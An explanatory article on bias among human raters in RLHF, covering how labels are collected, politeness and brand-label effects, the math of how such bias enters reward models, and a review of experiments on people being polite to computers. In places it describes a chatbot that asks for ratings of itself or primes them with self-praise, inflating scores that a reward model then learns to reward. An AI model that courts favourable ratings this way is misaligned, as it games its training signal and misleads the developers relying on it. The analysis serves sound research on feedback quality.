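# Evaluator identity and rater bias in human feedback for AI training

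## How human ratings are collected for AI training

Companies that build AI chat systems train them partly on people's judgments. Someone scores an answer or picks the better of two, and the company uses many such judgments to change how the system answers later. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgment involves a rater (the person who scores or chooses), a rated system (the AI system whose output the rater judges) and an asker (the person, program or device that puts the rating question to the rater). The asker is often a company or a researcher, but sometimes it is the rated system itself.

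Developers still use human judgments to train new models, but these are no longer the only source of feedback. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and says that feedback from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may be used in training. It does not state how much of the preference data came from people. Developers also have AI models do some of the judging. This is cheaper, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it may pass on the judging model's biases.

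### From a click to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers a rater judged better. For example, a rater might see the question "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" with two answers. Answer A takes four sentences and recommends blotting with cold water. Answer B runs to a page, with several cleaning products and a warning about dyes. If the rater finds A more useful and clicks on it, a database stores the question, both answers and a label showing that the rater chose A.

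Before the model wrote A and B, its developers trained it on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A perfect answer is hard to write, but most people can tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons rather than continuing with examples alone.

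The labels are then used to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a rater would score an answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential example, used people's choices between pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. Some summaries came from the model in training, some from an earlier version of it, and some were the dataset's reference summaries. From these choices, the reward model learned to predict the log odds that a given summary was the better one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Once trained, a reward model can give a numerical score to any answer to any question, including answers that no person has read.

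In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from a reference copy of the model. If raters consistently preferred shorter answers on most topics, the policy will tend to write shorter answers.

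According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data and reward models in production, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a one-time procedure. Raters' habits can therefore affect the model more than once, which textbook diagrams don't reflect because they show RLHF as a single pass.

The label in the rug example records that A won, but not why. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, describes a piece of feedback *y* as depending on an example *x* and random noise *ε*, with the rater's wishes assumed to follow some consistent reward function. Over many labels, random errors in opposite directions largely cancel. But if raters lean towards an answer because they recognise the company that made it, the error always points the same way, and collecting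 more labels won't remove it.

Common quality checks would not catch a bias that all the raters share. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, gathered three to five independent judgments of each pair. It kept the three that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two steps in strength of preference. This kind of filter removes careless or eccentric raters, but it may even favour a shared bias, because raters who have the same bias also tend to agree.

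### Scores and choices

Raters give a preference label by comparing two answers, and an absolute rating by scoring one answer or conversation, such as with one to five stars or a thumbs-up. Both can be used for training, but each omits some information.

A simple preference label does not record how strongly the rater felt. A rater who slightly prefers one answer and a rater who thinks the other answer would do damage give the same label, so some projects, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, also ask for the strength of the preference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites earlier research to argue that comparisons also tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers and flatten differences of opinion that a score would preserve. Scores, however, depend on how each rater uses the scale. Two raters who think equally well of an answer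 may give it different scores, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon.

Rater bias can affect absolute ratings and comparisons differently. If a rater is generous towards a particular system and adds a star to everything it writes, that system's absolute ratings go up. When the same rater compares two answers from that system, both get the extra star, so the choice doesn't change. When the answers come from different systems and the rater knows which is which, the generosity can decide the choice, especially if the answers are close in quality. Evidence of inflated star ratings is therefore not enough to show that preference labels are wrong, or vice versa.

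### Where the ratings come from

Much of the labelling is paid work. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers may direct such workers closely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that they also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

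Other ratings come from volunteers on public comparison sites. On Arena, the best known of these, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and only then learns the models' names. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it builds its public leaderboards from the votes and shares some of the feedback with model developers.

A third source is the rating buttons inside a product, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a ChatGPT user clicks one, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, with storage for up to five years.

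The newest setting is an interview conducted by an AI system. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on Claude, and tested it in ten- to fifteen-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. A later round reached almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. These interviews produce conversations and opinions rather than preference labels, so they influence a model less directly than choices between answers do. Still, Anthropic says the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

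### What a rater may know

Raters in these settings differ in what they know, or think they know, about which system produced the answer, who is asking for the rating, and what the rating will be used for. These three kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse.

Raters differ most plainly in how much they know about the system they are rating. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down knows that ChatGPT wrote the answer. Arena visitors are not supposed to know which models they are comparing until after they vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official rankings only if the models were anonymous at the time. Paid raters are often somewhere in between. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform earned one cent per comparison to judge "two AI-generated answers (A and B)", so they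 knew that a machine had written both answers but not which machine. That was an evaluation study, and its judgments did not train a model. Daynauth and Mars (2024), in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, withheld the models' names from their raters and shuffled the order of the answers to keep out preconceived notions about a model's abilities or popularity. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how large the problem would have been without it.

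Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer matter even when the interface hides the source. A rater who decides from the style that ChatGPT wrote an answer may treat it as ChatGPT's, whether or not the guess is correct.

Who asks for a rating can affect the answer, even when the rater knows just as much about who did the work. For example, a pupil who was bored throughout a lesson tells the teacher it was good, then tells his brother that evening that it was dull. The pupil knew both times who had taught the lesson, but he may have wanted to spare the teacher's feelings or stay out of trouble, and he had neither reason to hide his opinion from his brother.

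Hiding or revealing the name of the rated system addresses only part of the problem, because who asks for the rating may also matter. A chatbot that ends a conversation with "Was I helpful?" is asking about itself, while a researcher who later puts the same question on a separate web page is asking about the chatbot. In both cases the rater knows which chatbot is meant. Only experiments can settle whether people are as polite to a chatbot that asks about itself as they are to a teacher who does. A thumbs button is harder to classify. It appears beneath the chatbot's words, but the company put it there, so a user might take the request for a rating as coming from the chatbot, the company, or nobody in particular.

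The use of a rating can change while everything else stays the same. Pupils who expect a questionnaire about their teacher to be ignored may fill it in differently from pupils who expect it to decide whether the teacher keeps the job. Raters of AI systems also differ in what they expect. Anthropic tells interview participants beforehand how it plans to use their responses. For the thumbs buttons, the explanation is on a help page, and it is unclear how many of the people who click have read it. Some may think they are teaching the model directly, others that they are filing a complaint.

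When a Claude user talks to Anthropic's AI interviewer about Claude, the interviewer and the system being rated are nearly the same, and the user has been told what the answers are for. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in its 2025 test. It listed "demand characteristics" among the limitations, meaning cues from which participants can infer what result the investigator hopes for. The professionals it interviewed knew that an AI system was asking them about AI, and this could have changed their answers. In a survey afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale. They may have been that satisfied, but politeness could also produce high ratings, and the figure alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

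Ratings may be unstable enough to be affected by a model's name or by a chatbot asking about itself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever cues the situation offers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures concern inconsistency in general and don't isolate the effect of either cue, which could be strong or negligible.

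The question is whether people rate the same answers differently when they know the system, the asker or the purpose, and if so, by how much and how this affects a model trained on the ratings. If people rate a famous model above an obscure one with both names shown, the famous model may simply have written better answers. To measure the effect of the name, researchers have to show different raters the same words under different names. To measure the effect of the asker, they have to have different askers pose the same question about the same machine.

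## Why raters may shade their judgments, and how that reaches a reward model

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a rater might report something other than a plain judgment of the answer. Some apply only when a machine asks about its own work. These would produce a politeness effect, in which the rater gives a more favourable rating because the machine being rated is the one asking. Others require only a source label, which is whatever the rater has heard about who or what produced the answer. A label effect is the difference in ratings when the label changes but the answer's wording does not.

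### Sparing the asker's feelings

As mayor of New York, Ed Koch used to ask crowds "How am I doing?" In *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book on how people treat computers and television, Reeves and Nass use his question to illustrate two rules of ordinary manners. People who answer the mayor in person will be kinder than people who answer a newspaper's pollster. Their answers will also vary less, since almost everyone tells the mayor that things are fine, while the pollster hears the full range of opinion. The mayor can add pressure by first saying he thinks he is doing great, because a critic then has to contradict him as well. A chatbot that ends its answer with "I hope that clears things up!" before asking for a rating may have a similar effect.

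An influential account of such kindness rests on face, the public image that a person wants to keep up. Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, studied polite speech in Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and argued that the same general principles underlie all three. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, explains that face in their theory covers two wants, to be approved of by others and to be left free to act. Saying something that endangers either want is a face-threatening act. Telling someone that their work deserves two stars out of five is one such act, and a rater can avoid it by giving a higher rating.

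Brown and Levinson's theory assumes that speakers are rational and choose their words to achieve a goal. This makes it awkward to apply to a computer, which has no public image to lose, at least in the eyes of a rater who stops to think about it. Dimitrova-Galaczi also describes a view of politeness as conformity to a society's standards of behaviour. On that view, a diner may tell the waiter that the meal was fine out of custom, without considering the waiter's feelings, and the custom could carry over to answering the same question from a machine. A rater who is polite to a machine must therefore either believe that it has something to lose or be acting out of habit.

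### Habit or belief

The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s, holds that habit is enough to make people apply social rules to computers. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) review experiments in which people did so, including by applying gender stereotypes. By "mindless" they mean that people follow a script learned from dealing with other people and overlook signs that it doesn't fit, though they still know the computer is a computer. Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation: for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people err towards treating doubtful cases as human.

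Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, give two conditions for the theory to apply. The machine must show enough social cues, and the person must see it as the source of the message rather than a channel for someone else's. A chatbot meets both conditions. The second condition matters for thumbs buttons because, under CASA, a user who sees them as the company's feedback form has no reason to be polite to the chatbot when clicking. How many cues are enough remains undefined.

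Reeves and Nass concluded that their participants were polite to computers unconsciously. The participants used computers daily, rated a computer more favourably when it asked about itself, and afterwards denied having been polite to it. Reeves and Nass therefore reject the alternative explanation, conscious anthropomorphism, in which the rater believes that the machine has human characteristics, such as feelings that a bad score would hurt.

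The denials are weaker evidence than they look, since someone who had knowingly spared a computer's feelings might be embarrassed to admit it. Reeves and Nass also cite what participants told them to rule out politeness to the programmer, yet they argue in the same chapter that people often cannot report how they really feel or why. Their better argument is that participants assumed one person had programmed both computers, so consideration for that person should have raised the ratings on both. This rules out the programmer as the cause of a difference between askers, but it does not show that ratings given on the other computer were honest, because comparing two askers cannot reveal generosity that is equal under both.

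Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that habit and belief each explain people's responses in some circumstances, but neither explains all the findings. They cite Fischer and colleagues (2011), who found that some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they had noticed something odd and were not replying automatically. They also cite Lee (2010), who found that cartoon characters made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, although anthropomorphism predicts that they would. Lombard and Xu propose that unthinking responses dominate when a machine has strong humanlike cues, such as a face or a human voice, and that deliberate attribution dominates when cues are sparse, as when a driver names a cherished car. They class written language among the weaker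 cues but expect responsiveness to be enough by itself to prompt social responses, so it is unclear which mechanism should apply to a text chatbot.

This flexibility makes CASA hard to refute. Gambino and colleagues suggest that participants in studies with contrary results may have been thinking about what they were doing, in which case the theory did not apply to them. Lombard and Xu hold that their version would not be contradicted if people failed to treat machines as humans, because people also treat different people differently. An experiment in which nobody is polite to a chatbot therefore need not refute the theory, but several such experiments would refute the practical claim that chatbots inflate their own ratings by asking for them.

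### Explanations that don't involve manners

A rater may also shade a judgment to protect their own image. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and call its deliberate form impression management. Someone in publishing might mark a poem down after learning that an AI system wrote it, because colleagues would think less of them for enjoying it. Someone at an AI company might raise the score for the same reason. The effect depends on who will see the rating, so anonymity should weaken it.

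Reeves and Nass mention evidence that people answer sensitive questions more truthfully when a computer asks them than when a person does. A chatbot that asks about itself could therefore make a rater both more polite and less worried about appearances, so the rating could end up higher or lower.

Demand characteristics can produce results that look like any of these effects. If participants read the same paragraph twice, once labeled "human" and once labeled "AI", many will guess what the study is about, and those who want to help may rate the two differently. Reeves and Nass report that none of their participants guessed that the study concerned politeness or the number of computers. Each participant also gave ratings to only one asker, and having no other to compare it with is better protection than being asked afterwards what they suspected.

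Expectations can change what a rater thinks as well as what the rater reports. A rater who believes that a highly regarded model wrote an explanation may read a vague sentence charitably and honestly find the explanation better. This shift towards what the rater expected is called assimilation. The opposite effect, contrast, can occur when an answer falls so far short that the rater notices the gap, and disappointment pushes the score below what the same answer would have earned without the model's name. A famous name could therefore help a decent answer and hurt a poor one, and an average over both might show little effect even though the name had changed most of the ratings.

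A rater who cannot check a medical answer may reasonably treat the author's record as evidence of its quality. But the rating then reflects the author's reputation, when the developer wanted a judgment of the answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what should trigger a shift and in whether it should last.

| Explanation | When the machine asks about itself | From a name alone | With familiarity |
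|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the asker's face | Higher ratings | No shift | Fades once people see that the machine has no feelings to hurt |
| CASA | Higher ratings | A shift only if the name implies a social tie | Persists in the original theory, may change in later versions |
| Conscious anthropomorphism | Higher ratings | Possible, if the rater feels attached to the named system | Depends on whether use strengthens or weakens the belief |
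| Social desirability | Possibly less shading, if no person is listening | A shift in whichever direction looks good | Persists while others can see the answer |
| Demand characteristics | A shift if the rater guesses the hypothesis | A shift if the rater guesses the hypothesis | Persists |
| Expectation | No additional shift | A shift up or down | Changes as expectations become more accurate |

A label effect can be consistent with CASA. Gambino and colleagues cite an experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) in which people rated a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate than when it wasn't. A model's brand name doesn't suggest to most raters that they are on the same team, although it might to a loyal customer.

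Whether these effects fade is the least settled question. Reeves and Nass hold that people can override a social response, but only with effort they tend not to make when tired or busy. If so, a rater near the end of a long shift would be more prone to politeness than a fresh one. Gambino and colleagues argue instead that people who have lived with machines for decades develop separate habits for dealing with them.

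The evidence that they and Lombard and Xu cite is mixed. Serholt and Barendregt (2016) found that children's social responses to robots declined over time. But Kim and Lim (2019) found that people came to trust a smartphone agent over two months of use, and Johnson and colleagues (2004) found that more experienced computer users responded more warmly to a computer's flattery. None of these studies measured inflated ratings over time, so they don't show whether a politeness effect would disappear among people who use chatbots every day.

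### When the bias cancels

A simple model shows which shifts reach the training data. Write an absolute rating as a sum:

rating = *q* + *a* + *l* + *e*

Here *q* is the quality that the rater would report if nothing else influenced them, *a* is the effect of the asker, *l* is the effect of the label, and *e* is random noise that averages zero. Politeness belongs in *a* and expectation in *l*, while social desirability and demand characteristics can contribute to either. Now suppose that one rater scores answers A and B for the same asker. The difference between the two ratings is:

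rating(A) − rating(B) = (*q*A − *q*B) + (*l*A − *l*B) + (*e*A − *e*B)

The asker term drops out because it adds the same amount to both ratings. The label term also drops out if both answers carry the same label and it affects them equally. Reeves and Nass similarly advise product testers to show people two products and ask about the differences, because people who are comparing stop thinking about the polite response. The algebra supports this advice even if the rater stays polite throughout.

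The asker's effect on ratings need not cancel out when each system collects its own scores. Suppose two chatbots both deserve 3.8 stars. One asks for a rating in its own friendly voice, which adds 0.4 stars, while the other's developer sends a plain web form, which adds nothing. The averages are then 4.2 and 3.8. Having both chatbots ask for their own ratings would fix this only if raters were equally polite to both, and they might be more polite to a chatbot with a warm human voice than to one that only writes. A direct comparison can also be biased if one of the competitors asks for it. When a chatbot shows its answer beside a rival's and asks which is better, only its own answer benefits from the rater's politeness toward the asker.

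Within a single product, rater bias caused by who is asking does no harm to training if it shifts every score equally. If every answer gets an extra 0.4, the reward model scores everything 0.4 too high, but the order of the answers stays the same and reinforcement learning favours the same ones. But if raters are more polite after a warm, chatty exchange than after a curt one, as they may be, the reward model would learn to reward warmth even when the raters didn't think the warmer answers were better.

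### A worked example

For preference labels, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. With a label bias *b* in favour of answer A, it becomes:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(*r*A − *r*B + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The scores *r*A and *r*B are what the answers would earn without labels, and *b* is the difference between the two label effects, measured in log odds. If *b* = 0.4 and the answers are equally good, the one with the favoured name gets about 60% of the votes instead of half, because sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60. Leaderboards often express such results in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the favoured name adds about 70 points.

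If A is worse than B by 0.2, it should win 45% of comparisons. With the bias it wins 55%, so the majority prefers the worse answer. A has to be worse by more than 0.4 to lose most comparisons. The bias hardly matters when the difference in quality is large. An answer that is worse by 3 wins about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Label bias therefore distorts results most when the answers are close in quality, which is also when a developer most needs the votes to decide.

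With 50 independent comparisons of two equally good answers under the same bias, a typical 95% confidence interval for A's share of the wins would run from about 46% to 73%, which includes the correct value of 50%. With 5,000 comparisons, the interval would narrow to about 58.5% to 61%, which excludes the correct value.

A statistician cannot detect the error from the votes alone, because a real advantage of 0.4 with no bias would produce the same 60 to 40 split. The probabilities depend only on the sum *r*A − *r*B + *b*, so quality cannot be separated from bias if A always appears under the same name.

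### From biased labels to a biased model

A reward model usually receives an answer's text but not its author's name, yet it can still absorb the bias if the favoured system has a recognisable style. Suppose A's answers open with a short summary, unlike B's. Raters who favour A's name produce labels in which answers with a summary win 60% of the time, even though the summaries add nothing. The reward model can fit those labels by giving summaries a bonus of up to 0.4. It will then give the same bonus to a new model's answers, which no rater has connected with A. If nothing in the text distinguished A's answers from B's, the reward model would have no feature to attach a bonus to, and the bias would act as extra noise in the labels.

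Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small bonus, so a rater bias that changes only close votes can become a conspicuous habit in the finished model. When training penalizes departures from the reference model with weight *β*, the theoretical optimum multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward. If *β* is 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 for including a summary multiplies the odds of an answer with a summary, relative to an equally good one without, by e^4, or about 55. Training may stop well short of that optimum, so the actual effect may be much smaller.

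### What compressed ratings lose

Politeness can make ratings less informative even when it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an old version of a chatbot and 90% with a new one, but four out of five dissatisfied users click thumbs-up anyway. The old version then gets 94% approval and the new one 98%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about six times as many ratings.

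Reeves and Nass's rule that polite answers are more alike predicts this narrowing of ratings. But scores near the top of any fixed scale have little room to vary, so narrow ratings don't prove that raters were being polite.

More ratings can make the two versions comparable again without revealing which conversations went badly. Of every 100 conversations with the old version, 30 left the user dissatisfied, but 24 of those now have a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on individual conversations will learn from all 24 as examples of good work.

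## Experiments in which a machine asks about its own performance

Researchers can test for a politeness effect by having people use a machine and then varying only the source of the questions that ask them to rate it. Some participants answer on the machine they just used, and others answer the same questions on a different machine or on paper. In this same-machine design, all participants have had the same experience and know equally well what they are rating. If they are randomly assigned to where they answer and the ratings differ, the source of the questions is the likely reason.

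Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University first published such an experiment in 1994, and it became the best-known evidence that people are polite to computers. They reported a very large effect. Later experimenters tried phones, websites, a robot, a smart speaker and eventually desktop computers again, and most found a much smaller effect or none.

### The Stanford experiments

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) describes two experiments with 30 people each. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure from the original scripts and sets out the steps in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

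The participants, Stanford undergraduates familiar with email and word processing, first took a lesson on American culture from a computer. It showed them 20 facts, such as that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and after each one they indicated how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts from a stock of 1,000 to suit their knowledge, but everyone got the same 20 in the same order. This cover story was meant to make the lesson feel like an exchange with the computer rather than like reading.

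Participants then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The questions had no correct answers, though participants believed they did. The computer told everyone that they had got eight right, and it praised its own teaching as it went through the answers. After a question on teenagers and rock music, for instance, it said that it had provided very useful facts and had "performed extremely well".

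The machine's self-praise made clear which rating would be polite, so the experiment tested politeness under some pressure. People might be less polite to a machine that simply asks for a rating.

Finally, participants rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "competent", "fair" and "warm". Ten people did this on the computer they had been using, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. To keep human touches to a minimum, the researchers had the computer call itself "this computer", never "I", and avoid using the participant's name or suggesting that it had emotions.

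The researchers combined the 21 answers into one index, which averaged 5.6 when the computer asked about itself and 4.5 when a second, identical computer asked about it. Ratings given on paper were also lower than those given on the original computer.

Nass's team also calculated the standard deviation of each group's ratings for each adjective, which measures how much participants disagreed. It averaged 2.0 among those who answered on the same computer and 2.5 among those who answered on the other one, and the team read the narrower spread as a sign of less honesty. When bored participants politely answer 6 instead of 3, the average rises and the spread narrows. Crowding at the top of the scale can't explain the narrower spread, because the average of 5.6 is close to the middle.

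However, the spread is weaker evidence than the averages. The statistical test treated the 21 adjectives as 21 separate pieces of evidence, although the same ten people rated all of them. One unusually harsh participant would widen the spread on most of the adjectives.

Accounts differ on whether the computer in the first experiment talked. In the 1999 paper, the first experiment used text and the second used a voice, with the same result. Nass later described the voice experiment as the first, run on a black-and-white NeXT computer whose screen showed only answer buttons, and the text version as a follow-up. He may have been giving the order in which the team ran them. The effect did not depend on a voice, since it also appeared with text. Heyselaar seems to have repeated the text version, because the instructions she quotes rule out audio and come from page 1098, which is in the 1999 paper.

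### What ten people per group can show

Researchers often express a difference between two groups as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The Stanford gap of 1.1 points is a *d* of about 1.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 94% of the people who answered on the original computer would have rated it above the average rating given in the other room. This effect is unusually large, since a typical effect in social psychology has a *d* of about 0.43.

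With only ten people in each group, the estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6. Heyselaar's paper reports a p-value below 0.001 (the probability of a gap at least this wide if the asker made no difference). The test statistic reported with it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, which is still well under the usual threshold of 0.05.

An experiment with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 1.3 or more. Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. At this size, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.94 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, the experiment would find a significant difference about one time in ten, and a significant difference in the right direction would overstate the effect at least threefold. Readers who see only the significant results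 will then think the effect is much larger than it is.

The Stanford result occurred twice, which counts in its favour. If the true effect were 0.3, two successes in a row would occur about one time in a hundred, so luck is a poor explanation unless other attempts failed and went unpublished. The survey researchers Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger criticised the work for its tiny samples and its reliance on students in a laboratory.

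### Websites and phones

People using a website might see the site, the computer or the company behind the site as the thing asking them questions. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website in an experiment with 72 people. Changing the website made a significant difference (*d* = 0.49), but changing the computer did not. The interval for the website effect ran from 0.02 to 0.96, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. If people treat the site as the social partner, moving a chatbot's rating form to another device would achieve little as long as the form stayed on the chatbot's own page.

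Smartphones offered a stronger test, because people carry them all day and grow attached to them. *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), a University of Würzburg dissertation, builds on Carolus and colleagues' smartphone version of the Stanford experiment. In that version, 108 volunteers learned 20 facts about Canada from a test phone, took a quiz, and read on the screen that the phone had prepared them well. They then rated its tutoring on four adjectives. A third entered their ratings on the test phone, a third on another phone of the same model, and a third on their own phone.

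Ratings on the two test phones did not differ significantly. The published effect is *d* = 0.015, but its interval (−0.31 to 0.62) is centred at about 0.15, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. People who answered on their own phone rated the test phone lower than people who answered on the test phone did (*d* = 0.57, interval 0.10 to 1.04).

Attachment to one's own phone seems to have mattered more in this second result than feeling free to be honest on it, because a second test phone should also have made people feel freer, at least partly. The experimenters divided the own-phone group by how close people felt to their phones. The 19 who felt less close gave the test phone an average of 7.42 out of 10, not far from the 7.86 it received when it asked about itself. The 17 who felt closer gave it 5.60.

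Carolus and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own phone as a member of their group and rate other phones lower. If so, the machine that asks for a rating can lower it as well as raise it, and a user who rates one company's chatbot inside a rival's app might be harsher than usual. The evidence is thin, because people who love their own phone may rate other phones harshly wherever they answer. The analysis did not compare attached people who answered on their own phone with equally attached people who answered on the test phone.

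In the oldest of these phone experiments, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 people each did seven tasks on a handheld organiser or an early smartphone. When the device was present during the evaluation, people listed fewer things they liked about it and more things they disliked, which is the opposite of politeness. Their opinions seemed to depend much more on how well they had done on the tasks than on whether the device was there.

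A study of 25 people spread over five devices is too small to establish that a device's presence makes people harsher, but the result fits poorly with the idea that politeness to machines is automatic. It also suggests why politeness might be hard to find with real products. The Stanford computer told everyone that they had done fairly well, whereas these users had actually succeeded or struggled, and someone who has just failed to enter an appointment has a specific complaint.

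### A robot and a virtual person

If social cues make people polite to machines, a robot with a face and arms should get more politeness than a desktop computer. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 1999 paper and records it as failed. That replication, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), used a robot.

In that experiment, 107 students at the German military's university in Munich each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that the laboratory's bare walls made it uncomfortable. A hidden operator chose its lines from a script. Afterwards, either Pepper, a smaller robot called NAO or a tablet computer read out the rating questions, and the students answered aloud. The experimenters removed Pepper from the room unless it was asking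 the questions.

On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Conversation quality averaged 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36 respectively. Scores given to NAO and the tablet did not differ significantly, in statistical terms, from those given to Pepper. The tablet, which should have received the most honest answers, received the highest scores on both measures.

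Students who answered Pepper's questions had a stronger sense of being with someone than students who answered the tablet's (2.91 against 2.33 on the five-point scale), but they did not give Pepper better ratings. They may have had little need to be polite, because someone who has enjoyed a short, pleasant conversation can truthfully say so. This would explain the high scores for conversation quality better than the middling scores for likability. The students may also have been polite whichever of the three askers questioned them. They were speaking aloud in a laboratory, and on average they said they had thought a moderate amount about the human behind the machine.

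An earlier experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues used MAX, a life-sized virtual man on a screen. The 63 participants rated him in answer to his own questions, on a questionnaire in the same room, or on a questionnaire outside it. They rated his competence higher when he asked than on the questionnaire in the same room (*d* = 0.66). Competence ratings did not differ significantly between his questions and the questionnaire outside, and ratings of his friendliness, naturalness and liveliness did not differ significantly in either comparison. Four scales and two comparisons give eight tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a third of the time even if MAX's questions had no effect.

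In a master's thesis on politeness, praise and teamwork, *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, Chiasson (2004) tested politeness with a computer tutorial about animals. She found little evidence for any of these effects in children, who responded positively whether or not the program used the social techniques. Their enthusiasm left little room for politeness to raise their ratings, so the result is weaker evidence about politeness than it would have been if the ratings had been lukewarm.

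### A smart speaker

Schneider reports the clearest positive result since the Stanford experiments. In a laboratory furnished somewhat like a living room, an Amazon Echo asked students 25 questions about university life, supposedly to collect advice for newcomers. It then thanked them politely, apologised that it might have misunderstood them, or told them that they had spoken unclearly or their answers made no sense. Next it asked them to rate it from one to seven on questions such as "How polite was I?", and they answered aloud. Finally, they rated the speaker again in an online questionnaire on a desktop computer.

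Schneider excluded 31 of the 131 participants because their sessions had unintended technical errors. The other 100 rated the speaker as friendlier when it asked than when the desktop computer did. Ratings fell from 5.35 with the speaker to 4.96 with the computer among participants the speaker had thanked, from 4.86 to 4.54 among those it had apologized to, and from 4.51 to 3.94 among those it had blamed. The average drop was a little over 0.4 points. Even people the speaker had just insulted seem to have rated it more kindly when it asked.

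However, the experiment changed several things at once. Every participant rated the speaker aloud first and in writing second. First impressions may have faded, and people may use a seven-point scale differently in speech. A pleasant voice may also make the speaker seem friendlier while people are hearing it, even if they aren't trying to be polite. Half the participants should have started at the desktop computer, and a separate group should have given spoken ratings to a different speaker. Without those comparisons, the 0.4-point difference could be due to politeness, the order, the voice or a mixture.

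Unlike friendliness, competence was rated almost the same on both devices when averaged over the three groups. A general decline between the first rating and the second would have lowered both, so the order alone is unlikely to explain the result. Participants who had received an apology tended to rate the speaker as less competent when it asked, though this tendency was not statistically significant. Schneider suggested afterwards that they were agreeing with the speaker's criticism of itself, which fits the rule of manners behind the Stanford experiment, that people go along with what the asker has just claimed.

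For AI training, the split between friendliness and competence matters more than the overall score. Asking users whether an answer was correct or useful measures something close to competence, which the speaker's own questions did not inflate, while asking whether they enjoyed the conversation is closer to measuring friendliness. But Hoffmann and colleagues found the reverse with MAX, a difference in competence and none in friendliness, so designing a rating form around Schneider's result would be rash.

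### Repeating the original on desktop computers

All these experiments changed the machine, and most also changed the questions, so any failure to reproduce the original result could be due to those changes. In 2022, Heyselaar ran the experiment on ordinary Dell computers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, keeping the original facts, test, self-praise and rating adjectives. She left out the paper condition because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. Of her 132 participants, 74 rated the computer on that same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

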